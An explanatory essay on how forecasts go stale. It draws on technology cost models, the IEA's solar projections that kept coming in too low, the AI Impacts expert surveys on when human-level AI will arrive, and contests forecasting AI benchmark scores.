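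Technologies that improve faster are usually more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, volatility was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, and this line accounted for 87% of the variation. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect such a close relationship. They suggest that investment in technology may trade risk against return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

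The same formula shows how a forecast loses accuracy with age. If the forecaster knew the trend exactly, replacing a forecast that was *a* years old would reduce the expected squared error by *a*K², whatever the horizon. When the trend is estimated from ten years of data, more distant forecasts lose accuracy somewhat faster. Replacing a year-old forecast then reduces the expected squared error by 1.9K² if its original horizon was five years and by 2.9K² if it was ten.

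Volatility matters much more. K² is 0.144 for DRAM and 0.0004 for milk, a ratio of 361. If shocks arrive evenly through the year, a DRAM forecast loses about as much accuracy in a day as a milk forecast does in a year.

### Experts and models on energy costs

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar panels, which had been falling by about 10% a year and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their figures imply a central forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, with a two-thirds chance that the price would be between $0.05 and $0.42. They gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013. If they had not allowed for runs of good and bad years, that chance would have been about 1%.

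Experts asked about energy costs have tended to give narrower ranges than models do. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, structured exercises in which specialists give numerical estimates. Meng and colleagues made the other forecasts with four models, using only data from before each forecast date. Some models related cost to time, as Moore's law does. Others used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The researchers then compared all the forecasts with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after each forecast.

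A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the outcome nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' central forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Both approaches produced central forecasts that were too high for five of the six, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, a research institute that took part in the study.

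Fear of ridicule may have kept the experts from forecasting larger falls in cost. Gambhir, a researcher quoted in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, said that experts risk being laughed at if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, although solar costs had already fallen that much in a decade. In Farmer and Lafond's model for solar panels, a fall of at least that size has about a one in five chance.

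Meng and colleagues suspect that the models erred because policy and social change sped up progress across the whole energy sector. If so, the six misses share a cause, and the bias may not apply outside energy. In Farmer and Lafond's broader collection of technologies, progress was slightly slower than predicted at long horizons.

Switching between Wright's law and Moore's law offers little protection against forecast error. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. They give the same forecast if production grows at a steady rate, so agreement between them adds little confidence.

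Experts may be more useful when asked about something other than cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which specialists judge how complex a technology's parts are and how much customization they need. The researchers use the record of similar technologies to convert the answers into a rate of cost reduction. For two kinds of solar power and onshore wind, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs. That is encouraging for technologies with no cost history, though the researchers ran the check after the costs were known.

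### Solar projections that stayed too low

In the 2002 to 2010 editions of its annual *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2015. The world added 50 GW, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from Unearthed, the news outlet of the campaign group Greenpeace.

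The agency did use new data. As Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, it raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then projected that yearly additions would stay at about that level. Even in 2018, its main scenario had additions declining steadily until 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. Additions had risen from less than 20 GW in 2010 to 40 GW in 2014 and 97 GW in 2017, by the count in the IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*

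Those three figures show that reissuing a flat projection reduces the error but does not improve the method. A forecaster who assumed in 2010 that additions would stay constant would have predicted about 20 GW for 2017, which was 77 GW too low. With the same method in 2014, she would have predicted 40 GW, which was 57 GW too low. The 2010 forecast was too low by a factor of two after four years, and the 2014 forecast was too low by a factor of 2.4 after only three.

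Updating a forecast's starting point corrects for past shocks but not for an error in the trend. Additions grew by about 25% a year between 2010 and 2017. At that rate, a flat projection is too low by a factor of three after five years and more than nine after ten, however recent its starting point. Farmer and Lafond's method also stays the same from year to year, but it re-estimates the trend each time.

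Revisions are also a poor measure of staleness when every new forecast repeats the old mistake. In the example, the revision is 20 GW, or 400 when squared, but the squared error falls by 77² − 57² = 2,680, nearly seven times as much. The squared-revision measure requires the latest forecast to be well calibrated. There was good reason to doubt that it was, because projections had been revised upward year after year and outcomes had still exceeded them each time.

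### The agency's defence

The IEA responds that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its main scenario at the time described where existing policies and stated ambitions would lead, and governments kept adopting new ones. According to Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?*, the agency made the same point in its 2025 outlook, calling its Current Policies Scenario "not a forecast or a prediction", although many headlines treated it as one.

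A projection of what happens under present policies isn't wrong merely because the policies changed. But it is still a claim about what those policies would produce, and critics doubt that new policies can explain such large errors. Unearthed points out that governments' ambitions for solar did not increase tenfold between 2005 and 2010. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher who charts the projections against actual installations, makes a similar point in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020). He argues that explaining the errors this way would require a large amount of unplanned subsidy every year, which did not always happen.

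Koomey finds the flat line hard to reconcile with the economics of solar panels, whose cost has fallen by 20 to 25% with each doubling of total production. If the world kept adding 100 GW a year for two decades, panels would become much cheaper, which should attract more buyers even if policy didn't change. He suspects that the agency's model may contain arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid can absorb.

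The defence also doesn't apply to the publications that the agency does call forecasts, which were too low as well. In May 2021 the agency raised its six-month-old forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% (Evans, 2021, *‘Exceptional new normal’*). By December 2022 its forecast for renewables growth was 76% higher than two years earlier (Gabbatiss, 2022, *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*). The agency attributed part of that increase to new policies.

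Other forecasters also underestimated solar power, so hostility to it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, but installations had already reached about 135 GW when PV Tech published *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* shows that even Greenpeace's projections were too low.

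It would also have been unsafe to assume that solar energy would keep growing at its old rate. Farmer and Lafond extended its historical growth and got 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, which will be far too high. In a column for pv magazine, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer note that one IEA scenario needs 15,500 GW of solar capacity to supply 18% of primary energy, and the world installed 593 GW in 2024. Their study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, summarized in the same column, found the agency's projections of total energy demand largely accurate. Total demand changes slowly, so a yearly update with much the same method was good enough.

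The IEA replaced its main scenario in 2019 and gave solar a much larger role. In November 2026 it forecast 3,600 GW of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031, as Touriño Jacobo reported in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026). That averages 600 GW a year if the period covers six years, or 720 GW if it covers five, which is not far above the 2024 figure. The IEA may again be underestimating growth by forecasting nearly flat annual installations, or growth may at last be slowing.

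## The same questions put to AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024

Solar panel prices are recorded, but there is no similar record of how close AI is to doing every human job. The nearest substitute is to ask AI researchers the same questions every few years and compare their answers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has done this four times with its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. According to the group's *FAQ* on the survey's methods, almost all the questions have stayed the same, apart from a few additions and small updates to the task descriptions.

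### How the survey works

The organizers write to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2022 they contacted a random half of those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 people took part. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and offered each participant $50. Of the roughly 18,500 people who received the invitation, 2,778 responded. The organizers revealed little about the survey's content in the invitation, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions about AI.

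Each person answers only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI. Another 774 answered a question about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about when the technology will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The survey also covered 39 tasks, each with estimates from about 250 people.

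Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Half estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points to get a probability for every year, then average these probabilities across respondents. If one person gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2050 and another gives it 20%, the average is 50%. The date people usually quote from the survey is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

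### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The table shows the combined forecasts that Grace and colleagues report for the first three surveys. The 2016 counts include some answers that would have been excluded as invalid in the later surveys.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: number of answers | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| HLMI: 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI: 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
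| Full automation: number of answers | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| Full automation: 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation: 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Almost all of the change in the HLMI median came in the 14 months between the last two surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and many governments began to discuss regulating AI. The forecast date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier over the same period.

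Anyone who had used the first two surveys to decide how often to redo the forecast would have redone it far too rarely. At the 2016 to 2022 rate, the HLMI date would take 30 years to move by five years, while at the 2022 to 2023 rate it would take five to six months. The average rate over the whole period, about two years per year, poorly describes both the stable years and the sudden fall.

Other forecasts changed more between 2016 and 2022 than the median date for HLMI did. The expected date for full automation moved 26 years later, and the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance moved four years later. Respondents in the later surveys expected 15 of 18 specific tasks from the 2016 survey to take longer than respondents had expected in 2016. Chance may explain much of the change for full automation, because few people answered that question. Opinion may also have moved a long way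 and come back between 2016 and 2022, when AI Impacts ran no surveys.

A forecast date that stays the same can still reflect new information. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, and two-thirds of that time had passed by 2022 without it. Someone who held the 2016 forecast and learned nothing else should have moved the median to a date a few years later, because some of the early dates had been ruled out. The median instead stayed near 2060, so researchers had in effect become slightly more confident of fast progress.

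The 2023 fall mattered much more for plans that depended on HLMI arriving by 2047 than for plans that depended on it arriving by 2027. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates in the 2022 survey implies about a 33% chance of HLMI by 2047, and the 2023 survey gave 50%. The squared-revision formula puts the staleness loss at about 0.03, three times the earlier example limit of 0.01. For HLMI by 2027, the same kind of estimate gives about 7% in 2022 and 10% in 2023, a loss of only 0.001. The 2022 survey was therefore badly out of date for designing a pension system but almost as useful as the 2023 survey for writing a three-year budget. This calculation assumes that the 2023 respondents were well calibrated, and their forecasts about mathematics give reason to doubt it.

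### Did researchers change their minds?

Most of the people who answered in 2023 had not answered in 2022, so the fall could reflect a change in who answered instead of a change in opinion. The new conferences do not explain the fall. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two original conferences with the rest and found that their HLMI dates differed by about three months and their full automation dates by about six years. Time spent in the field also made no significant difference to HLMI forecasts.

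Respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. But even if their share of respondents had risen by 20 percentage points between the two surveys, the combined date would have moved by only about two years.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the fall. Among people who supplied years, the average time to a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) after the researchers set aside the most extreme answers. For full automation, the average fell by 37.5 years (13 to 62), so it clearly fell, but by an uncertain amount. Because this comparison uses the years that people typed in, the curve fitting cannot have created the fall.

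The form of the question affects the forecasts more than the passage of time does. In 2023, respondents who supplied years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the answers of those who supplied probabilities implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate. The difference in form can't explain why the forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, because the organizers of both surveys randomly assigned half of the respondents to each form. Even the later 2023 forecast, 2057, is earlier than the combined forecast from 2022.

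The gap between HLMI and full automation is larger still, at 69 years in the 2023 survey (24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation). A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to consider four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name another that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Respondents also estimated how far their own areas of AI had come towards human level during their careers. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years, so the survey's estimates range from 19 to 93 years depending on the question.

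These differences matter less for comparisons over time. If a question makes everyone answer 20 years too late in both 2022 and 2023, the change between the two surveys is still correct. But somebody who needs the date itself, to plan a power station or a degree course, would still be using one that is 20 years too late.

### Choices made after the answers arrive

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recalculated the 2023 results in several ways to see how much they depended on the method of analysis.

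Adamczewski first replaced the gamma distribution with curves that match all three of a person's answers exactly. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through three points. One respondent had given a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave it 99.98%. The combined forecast hardly changed with the new curves, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

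The method of combining people's forecasts matters much more. If three researchers give HLMI chances of 5%, 10% and 90% by a certain year, the average is 35% but the median is 10%. Averaging gives more influence to the confident minority in the early years and to the doubtful minority in the later ones. An average curve therefore starts to rise sooner than a median curve but takes longer to reach high probabilities. Adamczewski prefers the median, mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

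His other big change was to pool the answers about HLMI and full automation with equal weight, because he considers the two questions to describe much the same event. Publishing two dates lets readers pick the one they like. He found that of seven articles citing at least one of the dates, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

| 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
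|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The headline date is 26 years later in the last row than in the first, twice the fall between 2022 and 2023, although the survey answers are the same. Anyone comparing two surveys should therefore check that the same method produced both figures. Minor corrections to the code and data also moved the 2022 HLMI date from 2059 to 2060, as Grace and colleagues note. That one-year shift is as large as the whole change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

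Adamczewski reanalysed only the 2023 answers, so his results show how uncertain the date is but not how much it would have fallen since 2022 under his method.

The 13-year revision is small compared with the width of the average HLMI curve, whose middle 60% runs from 2031 to 2110 in the table. A bell-shaped curve that wide would have a standard deviation of nearly 50 years, and a 13-year move would be unremarkable for a forecaster that uncertain. The comparison is loose because the curve's width comes partly from disagreement between people who may each be quite confident. In Adamczewski's pooled results for 2048, a quarter of respondents gave automation less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

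### Forecasts of solved mathematics problems

Most of the dates in these surveys are still in the future, but AI has already beaten the forecast for famous mathematics problems. The milestone, added in 2023, is for an AI given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, to "solve one without more input from humans". The 2023 respondents put the 50% date at 2050. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, and the median answer of more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054, as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

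The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 fits the milestone's wording closely, because OpenAI gave its model all six unsolved Millennium problems to attempt. The Riemann proof is a weaker match, because a mathematician did part of the work. But the list doesn't have to consist of Millennium problems, so an AI model arguably reached the milestone as early as May, when it disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

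If the Navier–Stokes proof counts as the event, it came about 24 years before the median date in the 2023 survey and 28 years before the median date in the 2024 survey. If the chance is the same every year, the 2023 median of 27 years implies a probability of about 7% that the event happens in the first three years, and the 2024 median of 29 or 30 years implies about 4% for the first 21 months. On those assumptions, the two forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.86 and 0.92, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The surveys' actual probability curves may have given the early years somewhat more or less probability.

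One early result is only weak evidence against the 2023 forecast. The 2024 survey is more troubling. In July 2024, between the two surveys, a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Yet the median date did not move earlier, and seems to have moved about four years later. The choice of respondents or the method of calculation could easily explain a four-year difference. Even so, replacing the 2023 forecast with one 14 months newer would have brought no benefit.

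Because the two surveys gave similar answers, the squared-revision formula would not have revealed the problem in December 2024. It would have implied that the older forecast had lost almost no value. As with the solar projections, agreement between an old forecast and a new one is reassuring only if there is reason to trust the new one.

Todd made a similar mistake when he gave this kind of result only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas. The survey respondents may have made the same assumption, and they had little time to examine it. The organizers estimated that the 2023 questionnaire took about 16 minutes. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive.

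In 2023, researchers also gave AI an even chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, "including generating the theorems to prove". Solving hundreds of open problems is substantial progress towards this. But people had already stated those problems, so solving them doesn't show that AI can also choose worthwhile theorems for itself. It is too early to count this forecast as another miss of about 20 years.

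The surveys' early dates for general ability have held up better. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, so the forecast earned a Brier score of 0.01. That result is also weak evidence, since forecasts of 2% and 20% would both have scored well. But it is a reason not to use the mathematics results to move every date in the survey 25 years earlier.

### Is human-level AI always 25 years away?

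An old complaint is that experts always expect human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats a version of it, noting that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so". If this were true, the median date would be useless to a planner, because it would move one year later every year.

Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 170 who answered, 72 came from the general AI group, whose members were already committed to the subject. The median year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040 overall and 2050 among the most-cited authors.

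The table combines their survey with two earlier polls that they describe and with the AI Impacts series.

| Survey | What machines must do | 50% chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, conference on general AI | Pass the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011, conference on machine intelligence | Reach human-level intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | about 27 |
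| 2016, AI Impacts | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022, AI Impacts | Same | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023, AI Impacts | Same | 2047 | 24 |

The AI Impacts surveys contradict the complaint that AI always stays the same number of years away. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier in both 2022 and 2023, and the remaining wait almost halved between 2016 and 2023. If researchers had kept HLMI 45 years away, the date would have moved later, to 2067 in 2022 and 2068 in 2023. Full automation of labour was never close to 25 years away in these surveys, which put it 122, 142 and then 93 years away.

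Older polls vary even more. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 people estimated when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 2% chose a date between 11 and 25 years away, 41% expected it to take more than 50 years, and another 41% said it would never happen. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 17% thought computers would show adult human intelligence within about 20 years, 19% chose 50 years, and 25% chose longer.

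The complaint is partly true of individual answers. According to Adamczewski, the typical respondent in 2023 who was asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI said 20. People seem to like round numbers, and 20 years conveniently means "in my lifetime, but not soon". The complaint may also apply better to people who volunteer predictions in books and interviews than to those who answer a survey, since a prediction 90 years out attracts little attention.

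The surveys in the table do not form one continuous record. The 2016 survey's date is 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's, but the 2016 survey set a much harder test. The methods also differ. Müller and Bostrom quote the median answer, and the mean of the same answers was 2081.

### How old the answers are when people use them

Survey forecasts are already old when they are published. Grace and colleagues collected their answers in October 2023, released a preprint in January 2024 and published the final paper in October 2025. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, still cited 2047 as the median from the latest large survey. That forecast was more than two years old, and the median had changed by 13 years between the previous survey and that one, which were little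 more than a year apart. The answers from December 2024 were not published until later in 2026, more than a year after they were collected.

Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. Publication delays make this worse, because when a yearly survey takes a year to publish, the newest figures are always between one and two years old. Publishing faster would therefore help as much as surveying more often, and would probably cost less. Neither would have improved the mathematics forecast, which was just as wrong when researchers made it.

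## One-year forecasts of AI benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so forecasters who predict next year's best score learn within a year how close they came, much sooner than those who predict human-level AI. In the first big contest, which began in 2021, forecasters missed the mathematics score by 38 percentage points. By 2025 the median forecasts were mostly closer, although one company's announcement made some of the starting figures out of date while forecasters were still answering.

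### Why scores follow an S-shaped curve

Most benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. When AI models can answer almost none of them, a better model gains only a point or two. Scores rise fastest when many questions are just beyond what current models can answer, and more slowly again once only the hardest questions and those with faulty answer keys remain.

Forecasters usually describe this pattern with a logistic curve:

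score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt)),

where t is time, a sets the starting level and b sets the speed. At any moment the score rises at a rate of b × score × (1 − score), so a benchmark at 50% improves almost three times as fast as one at 10% or 90%. If a score goes from 5% to 20% in a year, the curve gives 54% a year later, then 85%, then 96%. Someone who extended a straight line would expect 35%, 50% and 65%.

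The curve is hardest to use near the bottom, where a few lucky answers change the forecast a lot. On a test with 300 questions, three extra right answers raise the score from 1% to 2%. At the speed in the example above, that moves the expected date for a score of 50% more than five months earlier.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. All six assume that scores follow an S-curve. The simplest fits the curve to the best models' scores by release date. The most accurate methods first forecast a measure of general ability, which had been rising in nearly a straight line, and then use an S-curve to convert it into a score. One such measure is the rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

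To test the methods, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. For the best models, the typical error was 12.5 percentage points when the forecast used only release dates, 9.5 when it used the Chatbot Arena rating, and 8.2 when it used a measure that combines other benchmarks. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the errors over a full year could well be larger.

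A forecaster also has to guess how much effort people will put into the software they use with a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, with Pimpale and colleagues' simple software, and 62% in the best public system that used the model.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The two that became well known are MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether AI could recognize actions in videos and whether it could classify images altered to fool it. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

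| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025.

Almost all of the rise in the MATH score came from one model, Google's Minerva. Google published its result on 30 June 2022, the deadline. If Google had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been about six points too high. The answer to a question about the best score on a particular day can depend heavily on when one company publishes.

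The prizes were small, roughly $20 per person per question, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group thought AI would probably still be below 50% in 2026.

The second round of forecasts was more accurate. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and a year later he compared them with other people's in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score by then was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again put MMLU far too low, with a median forecast of 72.5% in July 2022.

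These two rounds show how much a new forecast can improve on an old one. In August 2021, the Hypermind forecasters expected a MATH score of 21% in June 2023, which was 49 points too low. Eleven months later, Steinhardt's median forecast for the same date was only slightly too high. The old forecast had lost most of its value in a day, when the score reached 50%. Different people made the two forecasts, but skill can explain little of the difference, because everyone could see that score by July 2022.

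Steinhardt built his forecast by listing possible improvements and roughly estimating the gain from each. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, but the actual gain was about 19. He named most of the right causes but forgot that later models would train on more data and that a new model could be worse than the old one in some respects.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also ran in 2022, from June to October. The Forecasting Research Institute organized it and recruited 169 superforecasters and specialists. Most of the 172 questions were about the distant future, but 38 had resolved by mid-2025, when the institute scored the forecasts on them for *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

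Four of those questions were about what AI could do. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each actual outcome. The figures come from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* QuALITY is a reading test with long passages.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
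| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the olympiad, the specialists gave the outcome nearly four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but both groups did badly, with Brier scores of 0.84 for the specialists and 0.95 for the superforecasters. General progress in language models drove all four misses, so they are not independent evidence.

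Some of the superforecasters' forecasts were probably out of date when they made them. In the first stage, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to predict the Minerva result, perhaps because they ran out of time, and that the specialists may have done better simply because they had heard about it. The superforecasters had raised their forecasts by the final stage in the autumn.

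The superforecasters were too optimistic about at least one technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The specialists were further off, at $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no sign that even the median beat the trend rule. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The result is less useful for AI because the forecasters' big mistake there was to expect too little change.

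### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In December 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The research organization Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants. The organizers had recruited most of them through X and a monthly newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. The median participant expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, compared with 2047 in the large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

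| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Real programming problems | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | no change | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | no change | 60% | 72.6% |
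| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code that the AI model starts with, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. The final score covers only five of the seven tasks. FrontierMath has several hundred problems with answers that a computer can check, such as a number or a matrix. A model doesn't have to prove its answer, so it can sometimes reach it with an informal argument. Roughly a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. Epoch added Tier 4 in the summer of 2025, after the survey.

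The forecasters came very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but they were somewhat too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified and too pessimistic about OSWorld. Their largest error was 20 points, on Cybench. Based on the few dozen forecasters who explained their answers, Epoch suspects that some ignored the existing trend and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of more scrutiny.

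Some forecasters also gave 80% intervals. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these contained the outcome, which is good calibration.

### An announcement in the middle of the survey

In late December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a FrontierMath score of about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. The SWE-Bench Verified score also rose, from 55% to 71.7%. The organizers took several weeks to update the reference figures, and some people who answered after the announcement still based their reasoning on the old ones.

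Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 answered before o3 and 275 after it, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The earlier group's median for FrontierMath was around 30% too low, and the later group's was around 10% too high. The combined median was almost exactly right because these errors offset each other.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, registered her predictions on 13 December, about a week before the o3 announcement. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She still finished third overall.

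The later group may have overreacted to o3's 24% score, which came from OpenAI's own tests. Epoch's tests decided the outcome, and the highest score Epoch measured for o3 was about 19%. A forecaster who replaced 2% with 24% was using a more generous measurement as well as newer information.

### Risk levels and revenue

The survey had four questions about the levels of dangerous capability that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three levels rose. These three forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no outcome because OpenAI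 dropped that category in April 2025.

The question about weapons shows the limits of good benchmark forecasts. Many people argued that AI would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition of high risk also included giving substantial help to people with only basic training, and forecasters underestimated how soon AI could do this.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. It was $30.4 billion.

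The median forecast was too low partly because it started from old data. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the newer figure. The out-of-date starting point therefore accounts for around 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than forecast, by a factor of almost five.

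By contrast, forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, but about 0.6% did.

### Why were the 2025 forecasts closer?

The average error in percentage points has fallen since the first contest, but only because of a large miss on MATH in 2022. The four 2025 median forecasts on a percentage scale missed by an average of 10 points, compared with 13.5 points for the four forecasts for June 2022. Without MATH, the 2022 average is 5.5 points.

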